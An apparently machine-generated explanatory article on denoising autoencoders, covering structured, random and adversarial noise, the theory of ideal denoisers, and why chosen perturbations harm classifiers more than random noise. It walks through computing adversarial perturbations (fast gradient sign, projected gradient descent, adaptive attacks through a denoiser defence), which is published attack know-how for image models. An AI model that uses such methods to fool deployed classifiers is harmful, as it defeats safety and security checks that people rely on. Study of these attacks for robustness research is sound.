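# Structured noise versus random noise in neural network inputs, and the robustness of denoising autoencoders

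## Denoising autoencoders and three kinds of noise

A denoising autoencoder (DAE) is a neural network that learns to recover a clean input from a randomly corrupted copy. The input is usually an image, represented as a list of numbers, with one for each pixel, or three if the image is in colour. Engineers use DAEs and other denoisers on photographs, medical scans and microscope images. Researchers have also placed denoisers in front of classifiers, which are networks that assign images to categories, hoping to remove disturbances that would cause a wrong answer. However, a DAE normally trains only on random noise, so its training doesn't cover the stripes and blotches that cameras also produce, or the disturbances that an attacker can compute to cause an error.

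### The autoencoder and its corrupted input

An ordinary autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns the input x into a hidden code y (another list of numbers), and a decoder, which turns y into a reconstruction z of the same size as x. In the simplest version, y = s(Wx + b) and z = s(W′y + b′), where the function s maps each value into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the matrices W and W′ and the offsets b and b′ to reduce the reconstruction error, a measure of how far z is from x. A common choice is the squared error ‖x − z‖², the sum of the squared differences over all components. The images need no labels because each input serves as its own target.

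An autoencoder whose code has at least as many components as its input can reach zero error by copying the input, in which case it learns nothing about the data. The traditional remedy is a bottleneck, a code much smaller than the input. With a linear encoder and decoder and squared error, a bottleneck gives the same result as principal component analysis, which summarises data by the few directions in which they vary most.

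*Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2010) changes the autoencoder's training task without changing its code. The method randomly corrupts a clean input x to give x̃, then passes x̃ through the encoder f and decoder g. Training minimises the average of ‖x − g(f(x̃))‖², the squared difference between the output and the clean x. Copying the input no longer works, because x̃ still contains the corruption. Each image receives a fresh corruption every time it comes up in training, so memorising one noise pattern does not help either.

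Vincent and colleagues used three corruption processes:

- Gaussian noise adds to every component an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
- Masking noise picks a fraction of the components at random and sets them to zero.
- Salt-and-pepper noise picks a fraction at random and sets each one to its minimum or maximum value on the toss of a fair coin.

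Gaussian noise disturbs every pixel a little. Masking and salt-and-pepper noise destroy some pixels and leave the rest intact, so the network can restore the missing values only from how pixels depend on one another. For example, a blank pixel in the middle of a pen stroke was probably ink, because its neighbours are.

Vincent and colleagues wanted the DAE to learn a hidden code that they hoped would help a later classifier. Their aim was not to repair corrupted patterns, which people had trained networks to do since 1987, and they did not build the DAE as a defence against anything. They also deliberately kept spatial structure out of the corruption. In 1998, Sebastian Seung had trained a network to fill in a blanked-out square patch, which Vincent and colleagues describe as a structured form of masking. They preferred noise that does not depend on an image's layout, so that the same procedure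 would work on data without such a layout, including the codes inside a network.

### Random, structured and adversarial

Read noise in a digital camera is a good example of random noise. It is the error introduced while the electronics convert charge into voltage and read it out. Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026), in *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, treat it as one of several components of the noise in a raw image. The usual approximation is an independent Gaussian draw at each pixel with a fixed standard deviation σ. Simulating this noise requires knowing only σ, not the picture or the network that will process it.

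The same camera model also includes banding noise, which gives all pixels in a row one shared random value because the readout varies from row to row. An image of 28 by 28 pixels needs 784 separate draws of read noise but only 28 draws of row noise. Every possible pattern of row noise is a combination of 28 horizontal lines, so it occupies 28 of the 784 dimensions in which the image could change. This is structured noise, meaning that its components are correlated or its energy is concentrated in a few directions. The values are still random and do not depend on the image, but the pattern of correlation is fixed, and simulating the noise requires knowing that pattern.

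Nocerino, Colantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Denoiser Selection Without Noise Identification*, give recipes for other cases. They imitate the interpolation and filtering inside a camera by blurring independent Gaussian noise and rescaling it to the desired σ, which produces soft blotches. They imitate electrical interference by adding sine-wave stripes of set amplitude, period and orientation, so that only the wave's starting position is random. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Median2Median*, describe such noise as ubiquitous in biomedical imaging, remote sensing and industrial inspection. *Image Restoration Learning via Noisy Supervision in the Fourier Domain* (2025), citing work on camera sensors, adds that stripes are much easier to see than independent pixel noise.

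*Noise2Void* (2018) gives an early example of the trouble structured noise causes. The method trains a denoiser on noisy images alone and assumes that the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. In a test with a faint checkerboard added to the noise, the denoiser removed the unpredictable part and left the checkerboard plainly visible. On real microscope data, it revealed stripes made by the imaging system. These results show what can happen when a method's assumption about noise fails, though they do not necessarily apply to DAEs, which learn from clean targets.

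An algorithm can also produce structured noise. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one fixed pattern v that changes a classifier's answer on most photographs. Their procedure goes through a set of sample images. Whenever the current v fails to change an image's label, the procedure finds the smallest addition that does, adds it to v, and trims v back to a size limit. They tested six classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The resulting patterns changed the labels of 78 to 94 per cent of images not used in the computation, while altering no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 255. Computing a pattern requires a classifier and some sample images, but not the picture it will later be added to. A pattern can also work on classifiers other than the one it was computed for. The pattern for the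 network VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), later work extended universal perturbations to networks that locate objects or divide a scene into regions.

An adversarial perturbation in the stricter sense depends on the particular input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered in this way in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given a photograph x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that makes the classifier assign that label to x + r. In one demonstration they altered a series of photographs so slightly that the change is hard to see, and AlexNet labelled every one "ostrich". Because the perturbation depends on both the image and the network, its maker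 must have the image and, in the standard "white-box" setting, the network's architecture and all its weights. A perturbation made for one network often works on another to some degree, so an attacker can sometimes use a substitute network instead.

Noise is adversarial when someone selects it to cause a mistake, and noise can depend on the image without meeting that condition. Shot noise, the random variation in the number of photons reaching a sensor, grows with brightness, but nobody selects it to cause a mistake. A paper may also use the word "adversarial" when no attack took place. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) uses Perlin noise, a cloud-like texture from computer graphics, as its adversarial perturbation. One can generate Perlin noise without looking at the image or the detector. Unless someone tunes its settings against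 the detector, success in removing it is evidence only about structured noise.

### The size of a perturbation

Every definition of an adversarial example, from 2013 to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), requires the perturbation to be small. There are two standard measures of its size. The l2 size is the perturbation's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every component. The l-infinity size is the largest change in any single component.

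Much of the early work used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, each with 784 pixels whose values run from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 adds a squared change of 0.01 per pixel on average, or 7.84 over the whole image, so its l2 length is about √7.84 = 2.8. This length hardly varies from one noise sample to the next. The l-infinity size, which is the largest change to any single pixel, is usually above 0.3 because a few of the 784 changes will be large. Changing every pixel by exactly 0.1, some up and some down, also gives an l2 length of 2.8, but an l-infinity size of only 0.1. Two perturbations with the same l2 length can therefore differ threefold in l-infinity size.

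Unless different kinds of noise are matched in size, comparing them may show only that stronger noise does more harm. Szegedy and colleagues made a matched comparison, measuring size as the l2 length divided by √784 = 28, which gives a typical change per pixel. Adversarial perturbations averaging 0.062 on this scale, a length of about 1.7, made a small digit classifier misclassify every test image. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.06 produced an error rate of 2.2 per cent, barely above the 2 per cent on clean digits. Even with σ = 1, which makes the noise about sixteen times as long and the digits hardly readable, the classifier still got 51 per cent right. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similar gap for universal perturbations. They compared perturbations of length 2,000, on a scale where the average photograph has length 50,000. Their universal pattern changed about 85 per cent of one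 classifier's labels, while random vectors changed 10 per cent.

The units in which papers report noise can be misleading. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2014) prints the formula for change per pixel without the square root. Its figure of 0.084 for one digit classifier would mean a length of 8.1 under the printed formula, but 2.4 with the root included. The paper's values are close to those of Szegedy and colleagues for comparable networks, so the missing root is probably a slip. Pixel scales can cause similar confusion, because σ = 25 on the scale from 0 to 255 is almost the same noise as σ = 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1.

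### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong. The images stay fixed, and the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

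Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method. If J is the loss, the perturbation is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

Every pixel moves by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its own gradient, so the l-infinity size is exactly ε. A linear model shows why this works. Suppose it computes a score w·x from n pixels. Adding ε · sign(w) moves each pixel in the direction that raises the score, so the small changes add up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn, where m is their average size. With 784 pixels, m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the score rises by 3.9, though no pixel has moved by more than 0.1.

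A deep network is only approximately linear near a given image, so stronger attacks take many short steps. After each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient and, if the perturbation exceeds the size limit, projects it back to that limit. This method is called projected gradient descent. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the most widely adopted approach.

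When a denoiser D is placed in front of a classifier C, the whole system computes C(D(x)), and an attacker can differentiate either C alone or both networks together. In a static attack, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes C(x + δ) wrong, then submits x + δ to the whole system. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) calls such examples "oblivious" because they are computed without the denoiser. In an adaptive attack, the attacker looks for a δ that makes C(D(x + δ)) wrong. By the chain rule, the gradient for this attack is the classifier's gradient, taken at the denoised image, multiplied by the transpose of the denoiser's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The attacker uses this gradient to find changes that still harm the classifier after denoising.

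Some defences contain random steps, for which Tramèr and colleagues recommend averaging the gradient over many runs. If a step has no usable derivative, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a denoising step, the approximation can be as crude as the identity function, which means assuming that the denoiser's output equals its input.

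A denoiser can protect against static attacks but fail against adaptive ones. Gu and Rigazio trained a DAE on Gaussian noise and placed it in front of digit classifiers. It removed most of the harm done by static perturbations, but the combined network had adversarial perturbations of its own. One small experiment on digits is not enough to determine whether this was a defect of that particular DAE or a consequence of how all DAEs learn. The general question is whether a network that learns to remove random noise also learns to remove structured noise and adversarial perturbations.

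## What training on random noise teaches the network

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) introduced the DAE in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* as a way to prepare deep classifiers for training. Networks with several hidden layers often ended up with poor weights if training began from random ones. Researchers had found that it helped to train the layers one at a time on unlabelled data, then train the whole network on labelled examples. Ordinary autoencoders could be used for the first stage, but Vincent and colleagues wanted a better method.

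### Filling in the blanks

The 2008 experiments used only masking noise. The loss was the cross-entropy, which treats each pixel value as the probability that the pixel is white:

L(x, z) = −Σₖ [xₖ log zₖ + (1 − xₖ) log(1 − zₖ)].

Training minimised the average of L(x, g(f(x̃))) over the images and over random maskings of each one. Vincent and colleagues describe this as training the network to "fill in the blanks". They reasoned informally that a good code should capture regularities that involve many pixels at once. Such regularities survive the loss of some pixels, so the code of a damaged image should be almost the same as the code of the intact one.

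They also explained denoising geometrically, and later work has kept this explanation. Images of digits fill only a tiny part of the 784-dimensional space of images. Slanting a 7 or thickening its stroke gives another plausible digit, while changing its pixels independently almost never does. The plausible images therefore lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Corruption usually moves an image off this surface, and the denoising autoencoder learns to move it back, with bigger steps for points that are farther away. If the surface had 20 dimensions, Gaussian noise would on average have only 20/784 of its squared length, or 2.6 per cent, along the surface. Moving the image straight back to the surface would remove nearly all the rest.

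### The benchmark of 2008

To find out whether the codes were useful, Vincent and colleagues trained a stack of three DAEs. The second DAE learned to denoise the codes that the first produced from clean images, and the third did the same with the second's codes. They then discarded the decoders, added an output layer and trained the whole network on labelled, uncorrupted images. Most of the tasks were variants of MNIST, each with 10,000 training, 2,000 validation and 50,000 test examples. The models they compared it with included a stack of ordinary autoencoders and a deep belief network, which is built from restricted Boltzmann machines, another unsupervised method. The table gives test errors in per cent, with the masked fraction that worked best on the validation images.

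| Task | Ordinary autoencoders | DAEs | Deep belief network | Masked fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 3.46 | 2.80 | 3.11 | 10% |
| Rotated digits | 10.30 | 10.29 | 10.30 | 10% |
| Random-pixel background | 11.28 | 10.38 | 6.73 | 40% |
| Image background | 23.00 | 16.68 | 16.31 | 25% |
| Rotated, image background | 51.93 | 44.49 | 47.39 | 25% |

Structured backgrounds were harder than random ones, and denoising helped more with them. It cut the error by 27 per cent for image backgrounds and by 8 per cent for random pixels, where the deep belief network did much better than either kind of autoencoder. One plausible reason denoising helped less with random pixels is that a DAE can learn to predict a blanked pixel from its neighbours in a photograph, but a random background has no such pattern to learn. Denoising made no difference on rotated digits, although Vincent and colleagues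 brought the error there down to 9.53 per cent in their 2010 experiments. On a task of telling convex from non-convex shapes, the DAEs scored slightly worse than the ordinary autoencoders.

These figures are not evidence about removing structured noise, because the background was part of the clean image and the DAE had to reproduce it along with the digit. The finished classifier did not denoise anything either, since it kept only the encoders and received uncorrupted images. "Robust" in the paper's title meant that a code should survive partial destruction of the input and should help a later classifier. Vincent and colleagues measured how much the code helped by the classifier's error on ordinary test images. They did not search for the most harmful change to the input.

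The learned weights show the effect of the noise more directly. Each hidden unit in the first layer has one weight per pixel, so its weights form an image, or filter, of the pattern the unit responds to. Without masking, most filters trained on digits looked like random grey patches. With 25 or 50 per cent masking, many became detectors for strokes and parts of digits, and more masking produced larger patterns. Larger patterns make sense because, when half the pixels are missing, a small neighbourhood no longer contains enough information to restore them.

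### Small noise as a penalty on derivatives

An older result describes the effect of random noise in a formula. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, considered any network trained with squared error on noisy inputs, whatever its targets. Take one output y(x), a target t, and noise ξ whose components are independent, with mean zero and a small variance σ². The error on the noisy input is ½(y(x + ξ) − t)². A Taylor expansion gives

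y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

Now substitute this into the error, keep terms up to second order in ξ, and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξᵢ vanish because its mean is zero. The average of ξᵢξⱼ is σ² when i = j and zero otherwise. That leaves

½(y − t)² + ½σ² Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² + ½σ² (y − t) Σᵢ ∂²y/∂xᵢ².

The first term is the ordinary error without noise. The second is never negative and grows with the sensitivity of the output to the input. The third could have either sign, but Bishop showed that it is negligible when the noise is small. A sufficiently flexible network minimises the total error by outputting, for each x, the average of the targets that occur with x, apart from a deviation of order σ². The average of y − t is then also of order σ², which makes the third term of order σ⁴. (Bishop prints the third term with an extra factor of ½, apparently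 a slip, which doesn't affect the result.)

The remaining terms are the ordinary error and ½σ² times the sum of the squared derivatives. For a network with many outputs, the sum runs over every output and every input, and equals the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. Penalizing derivatives in this way is a form of Tikhonov regularization. Training with a little random noise thus has the same effect as training on clean inputs with a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its inputs. The penalty weights all input directions equally because the noise has the same variance in every direction, and noise with a different covariance structure would change that weighting.

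A DAE with a single linear weight shows how the penalty balances against the reconstruction error. Suppose the data has mean zero and variance s², the added noise has variance σ², and the network multiplies its noisy input by a. The average squared error is then (1 − a)²s² + a²σ². The first term comes from shrinking the signal and the second from noise that gets through. The error is smallest at a = s²/(s² + σ²). With σ = 0.1 and s = 1, the best weight is about 0.99, so the network keeps nearly all of its input. With the same noise and s = 0.01, the best weight is about 0.01, so the network removes nearly all of it. A linear DAE for Gaussian data applies this rule separately in each principal direction of the data. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so differences in how much the DAE keeps depend only on the variance of the data.

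Vincent and colleagues objected in 2010 that Bishop's equivalence rests on a Taylor expansion and holds only for very small additive noise. Masking is neither small nor additive, since it can change a pixel from 1 to 0. To support the objection, they trained a DAE with 200 hidden units on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural scenes, using Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. It learned filters that detect edges at particular positions and angles. An ordinary autoencoder with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, did not learn such filters at any of ten penalty strengths from 0.0001 to 1. This experiment gives the objection only limited support, because weight decay matches Bishop's penalty only in a linear network, and Vincent and colleagues did not train a network with the derivative penalty. Their mathematical point is still right, since the terms neglected in the expansion cannot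 be assumed to be small at σ = 0.5.

### The function an ideal DAE computes

Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, asked which function a DAE would compute if it had unlimited capacity, unlimited data and perfect training. Let p be the probability density of clean images, and let the noise ε be Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For a noisy input x, the reconstruction with the smallest expected squared error is

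r*(x) = E[p(x − ε)(x − ε)] / E[p(x − ε)],

where E is the average over draws of ε. Each x − ε is a clean image that could have produced x. The formula takes the average of all these candidates, giving more weight to images that are common and to images that need only a likely amount of noise to become x. The proof is short. Training can choose the output for each noisy input separately, and the point with the smallest mean squared distance to a set of candidates is their weighted mean. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents the same function as the "Bayes optimal denoiser", the conditional expectation of the clean input given the noisy one.

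Suppose the data consist of two equally common values, −1 and 1, and σ = 0.5. The formula reduces to r*(x) = tanh(4x). An input of 0.5 gives 0.96, because it almost certainly started as 1. An input of 0 is equally likely to have started as either value, so the output is their average, 0, which never occurs in the data. For the same reason, even a perfect denoiser gives a blurred image when several clean images could have produced its input.

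For small noise, Alain and Bengio derived a simpler form:

r*(x) = x + σ² ∂log p(x)/∂x + o(σ²),

where o(σ²) stands for terms that shrink faster than σ². The derivative of log p is the score, which points in the direction in which the density rises fastest in relative terms. To obtain this form, one expands p around x in the formula for the local average. Candidates on the more probable side get more weight, and this shifts the average by σ² times the gradient of p divided by p, which is σ² times the score. A DAE therefore moves its input a short way towards more probable images. It does so although nobody has given it the density p or any formula for it.

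The approximation is accurate only when the noise's standard deviation σ is well below the data's standard deviation s. In the linear example with Gaussian data, the approximation multiplies the input by 1 − σ²/s², while the exact factor is s²/(s² + σ²). If σ is a tenth of s, the two factors are 0.9900 and 0.9901. If σ equals s, they are 0 and 0.5.

An exact version also holds for any noise level. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Robbins (1956) and Miyasawa (1961). It has the same form but uses the score of the density of the noisy images, which is p blurred by the Gaussian. So a DAE trained on strong noise follows the broad outline of the data and misses fine detail. Alain and Bengio saw signs of this when they used a DAE to generate samples from a curve in ten dimensions.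 With σ = 0.1, the DAE seemed to model the original density with Gaussian noise of the same σ added.

Alain and Bengio's third result concerns the loss. For small σ, and assuming that the reconstruction approaches the input as the noise vanishes, the DAE's loss becomes

E[‖r(x) − x‖² + σ²‖∂r(x)/∂x‖²] + o(σ²),

where the second norm is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. This is Bishop's penalty for the case in which the target is the clean input itself, without the conventional factor of ½. Copying the input would make the first term zero, and a constant output would make the second term zero. The best compromise depends on the direction. Along the manifold the data vary, so the output has to vary with them and the gain stays near 1. Across the manifold there is little to reproduce, and a gain near 0 costs almost nothing. The penalty adds up squared gains over all directions, so it limits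 their average and not the largest of them.

Outside the small-noise limit, gains can exceed 1. Kadkhodaie and colleagues give the exact Jacobian of the ideal denoiser as the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one, divided by σ². Gain is therefore high where the noisy image leaves the clean one very uncertain. In the example with two values, an input of 0 is equally likely to have come from −1 or 1, so the variance is 1. With σ² = 0.25, the slope is 4, and the ideal denoiser enlarges small differences around that input fourfold.

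Alain and Bengio tested their theory on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane, with σ = 0.01. They trained the network several times and selected the two best-looking results. They drew r(x) − x as arrows, which pointed towards the nearest arm of the spiral, as the theory predicts. The arrows also shrank to nothing halfway between two arms, where the pulls from both sides cancel, so a small reconstruction error does not prove that an input is plausible. In another example, the arrows were correct near the spiral but wrong farther out, and some led to a false resting point away from all the data. The noise had been too weak to put enough training examples in those regions. Stronger noise usually fixed this but made the density blurrier.

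The same limitation applies in high dimensions, where the length of Gaussian noise hardly varies, so a DAE trained at a single noise level almost never receives an input much closer to its clean image, or much farther from it, than usual. The formula for the ideal reconstruction still specifies an output for such inputs, but the training examples do little to make the network produce it.

### The contractive autoencoder

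If noise acts as a penalty on derivatives, one can leave out the noise and impose the penalty directly. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, did this a year before Alain and Bengio's analysis. Their loss is the reconstruction error on clean inputs plus λ times the squared Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. For a hidden layer of sigmoid units, in which unit i has activation hᵢ and weights Wᵢⱼ, the penalty has a simple form:

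Σᵢ (hᵢ(1 − hᵢ))² Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ².

The penalty on the encoder's Jacobian takes about as much computation as the reconstruction error. Training can make the penalty small either by reducing the weights, as weight decay does, or by pushing the units towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat.

The contractive autoencoder and the DAE differ in which part of the network they make insensitive to small changes in the input. Rifai and colleagues penalised the sensitivity of the code, because a later classifier uses only the encoder. Training a DAE with noise makes the whole reconstruction less sensitive, and the decoder can provide part of that insensitivity. Alain and Bengio defined a variant of the contractive autoencoder that penalises the sensitivity of the full reconstruction, and they proved that its optimum has the same form as the DAE's when the noise is small.

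Rifai and colleagues compared five autoencoders as starting points for a classifier with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They used MNIST and a grey-scale version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Before training with labels, they also measured the average Jacobian norm of each encoder.

| Autoencoder | MNIST error | Jacobian norm (×10⁻⁴) | CIFAR error | Jacobian norm (×10⁻⁵) |
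|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.78% | 17.5 | 55.47% | 44.9 |
| Weight decay | 1.68% | 5.00 | 55.03% | 34.9 |
| DAE, masking noise | 1.57% | 7.87 | 49.03% | 4.85 |
| DAE, Gaussian noise | 1.18% | 0.86 | 54.81% | 4.94 |
| Contractive | 1.14% | 0.73 | 47.86% | 2.40 |

As expected from theory, training with Gaussian noise reduced the encoder's average sensitivity to its input, measured by the Jacobian norm, twentyfold on MNIST and ninefold on CIFAR compared with ordinary training. On MNIST, its classification error was also within four test images in 10,000 of the contractive autoencoder's. Rifai and colleagues point to a strong correlation between low sensitivity and low classification error, but the CIFAR results fit this less well. The two denoising autoencoders had almost the same Jacobian norm there, yet their errors differed by nearly six percentage points, so sensitivity alone can't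 explain how useful a code is.

Rifai and colleagues also looked at larger changes to the input. They drew random points at a fixed distance around each validation image and measured how far apart the codes were. This gives the average contraction in random directions, which training on Gaussian noise would be expected to improve. They also computed the singular values of the encoder's Jacobian, which are its gains along a set of perpendicular directions. The contractive autoencoder had the fewest large singular values, followed by the DAEs. They took this as a sign that both had found a low-dimensional manifold.

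### When trained networks come close to the ideal

A real DAE is trained on a finite set of images. If those images replace the full density in the formula for r*, the optimal output is a weighted average of them, which at low noise is the nearest training image. A network flexible enough to minimise its training loss completely would therefore memorise the training set. If a network works on new images, this is partly because its architecture and training procedure keep it from fitting the training set perfectly.

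Kadkhodaie and colleagues observed the change from memorizing training images to generalizing to new ones. They trained U-Nets, convolutional networks common in image processing, to remove Gaussian noise of all strengths from small pictures of faces, using training sets of one to 100,000 images. Networks trained on one or ten images denoised those images well but did badly on new faces. With 100,000 training images, the error was the same on training and test images at every noise level.

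In a second, more informative comparison, the researchers split the faces into two sets with no image in common, trained one network on each, and used both networks to generate faces from the same starting noise. Each network generated a face by applying its denoiser repeatedly, following its estimate of the score. With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000, the results were distorted versions of training faces. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same new face, which resembled nothing in either set. They had learned almost the same function from different images, which is good evidence that the function reflects faces in general, though both networks could still share the same error. The comparison tested new faces only under the noise used in training, so it doesn't show what happens under other noise.

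To look for shared errors, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined the denoiser's Jacobian at individual noisy images. In a network without additive offsets, the output equals the Jacobian times the input. One can then describe denoising as splitting the image into perpendicular patterns and multiplying each by its own factor. The patterns are specific to the image: they oscillate along its contours and across its smooth regions. A formula known as Stein's unbiased risk estimate explains why most of the factors are small. For a denoiser f, a noisy image y and d pixels, the mean squared error is exactly

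E[‖y − f(y)‖² + 2σ² tr ∇f(y) − σ²d],

where tr ∇f(y) is the sum of the diagonal entries of the Jacobian, which is also the sum of the factors. This is a counterpart of Bishop's penalty that holds at any noise level, so it escapes the objection of 2010. It charges for the sum of the factors instead of the sum of their squares, and it does so at the noisy images instead of the clean ones.

The network was then tested on artificial images for which the best answer was known, at least approximately. On images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, it was close to optimal. On images from a low-dimensional manifold, the best way to remove small noise is to project onto the manifold and discard everything else. The network came close to this, but it also kept part of the content in some additional oscillating patterns. It had learned to keep patterns that are useful in photographs, and it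 kept them here even though they were of no use. Training on random noise had not fully corrected this, even when the noise to be removed was random.

Smaller models allow exact calculations. Cui and Zdeborová (2023), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Denoising Autoencoders*, analysed a DAE with a narrow hidden layer and a skip connection, which adds b times the noisy input to the output. Their data came from a few Gaussian clusters, and the number of training examples grew in proportion to the number of input components. For two round clusters centred at μ and −μ, the ideal denoiser has a similar form. It adds a multiple of the input to a multiple of μ, and a tanh function sets the second multiple according to which cluster the input probably came from. They used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics, but the results closely matched simulations with 700 input components.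 The formulas also described the denoising of MNIST digits fairly well.

In this model, the skip connection preserves the individual detail of each input, and the narrow layer uses what it has learned about the clusters to remove noise. Without the skip connection, the DAE does little more than principal component analysis, and its squared error is larger by an amount proportional to the number of components. At high noise, however, the full DAE did worse than multiplying the input by the best constant. It could have represented that solution, but it overfitted with only as many examples as components. Stronger weight decay reduced the problem.

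A related calculation in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) shows that, in a two-layer DAE with a skip connection, the part of the squared error that grows with the number of components depends only on b and the noise level, not on the hidden-layer weights. A good choice of b accounts for most of the denoising performance in such a model, so a low average error is weak evidence that the network has learned the structure of the data. In *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections*, Ham, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025) found that the skip connection in two-layer linear DAEs can also make the result depend less on which training examples the network received, especially when the network has only slightly more capacity than it needs to fit them.

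## Why a chosen perturbation does more damage than random noise of the same size

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, that meet at decision boundaries. A perturbation changes the label when it moves the image across a boundary, and how large it must be to do so depends on its direction. This is true even without a denoiser in front of the classifier. The simplest case is a flat boundary.

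### A flat boundary in many dimensions

A linear classifier for two labels computes f(x) = w·x + b and chooses the label by the sign of f(x). Its boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0, and w points along the normal, the direction perpendicular to that surface. The distance from x to the boundary is D = |f(x)|/‖w‖. An attacker who knows w can move the image straight along the normal and reach the boundary with a perturbation of length D. If a perturbation points in any other direction, only its component along the normal changes f(x).

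A random direction has only a small component along the normal to the boundary. For a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions, the squares of the components along d perpendicular axes add up to 1. All directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/d. The component along the normal is therefore about 1/√d, and a random perturbation has to be about √d times as long as D to reach the boundary. This factor is 28 for an MNIST digit (d = 784) and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels (d = 150,528).

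Gaussian noise in d dimensions has length of about σ√d, but its component perpendicular to the decision boundary has standard deviation σ however large d is. Extra pixels therefore make the noise longer without bringing the image any closer to the boundary. This fits the matched comparison by Szegedy and colleagues, in which Gaussian noise with σ = 0.06 was about 1.7 long but would typically move an image only 0.06 towards or away from any flat boundary.

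The same calculation works for structured noise. For row noise on a 28-by-28 image, suppose a fraction s of the squared length of w lies in the 28 dimensions that row patterns occupy. Row noise of length L then has a mean squared component of sL²/28 along the normal, compared with L²/784 for isotropic noise. The two are equal when s = 1/28, the value expected if w were unrelated to rows. If w consisted entirely of row patterns, row noise would typically move the image √28, or about 5.3, times as far towards the boundary as isotropic noise. Structure therefore makes noise more harmful to a linear classifier only when it concentrates the noise in directions to which the classifier is sensitive.

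### The worst case in a random subspace

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied what they call the semi-random regime, in which the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace that changes the label. This regime ranges from a random direction at m = 1 to an ordinary adversarial perturbation at m = d, where d is the dimension of the input.

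For a linear classifier, the best perturbation in the subspace points along the projection of w onto it. A random m-dimensional subspace retains about m/d of the squared length of w, so the projection is shorter than w by a factor of √(m/d), and the perturbation has to be longer than D by the inverse factor:

smallest size in the subspace ≈ √(d/m) · D.

When m is at least 250, the true value is usually within about 15 per cent of this estimate. It varies much more when m = 1, because a single random direction may run almost parallel to the boundary.

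With m = 0.01d, the attacker gives up 99 per cent of the dimensions and needs a perturbation only √100 = 10 times the worst-case size, D. For the 224-by-224 photograph, the attacker would use 1,505 randomly chosen dimensions and a perturbation of 10D, compared with about 388D along a single random direction. If D is small enough, people may still not notice a perturbation of 10D.

Deep networks have curved boundaries, so Fawzi and colleagues needed a condition on the curvature. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and otherwise stays inside one region. The smallest such radius R, over all points and both sides, gives the curvature 1/R. The √(d/m) law still holds, with somewhat looser constants, if

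D/R ≤ 0.2 · m/d,

apart from a factor close to 1 when m is large. For m = 0.01d, R must be at least about 500D. A rough calculation shows why this is flat enough. The perturbation has length 10D and runs nearly parallel to the boundary. Over that distance, a surface of radius 500D bends away from its tangent by about (10D)²/(2 × 500D) = 0.1D, which hardly changes where the perturbation crosses.

R is hard to measure for a real network in thousands of dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers, and the boundaries looked almost flat except where more than two regions met. The curvature they estimated from these slices met the condition even for m = d/1000. A slice can miss bending in other directions, so their direct test of the law is better evidence. They tested LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and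 two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet. For 1,000 images per network, they computed the smallest perturbation in a random subspace and the smallest one overall, and compared their ratio with √(d/m). For subspaces from d/4 down to d/100, the average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. Results for single images varied more, especially for MNIST at d/100, where the subspace has only about eight dimensions and the standard deviation was 0.34.

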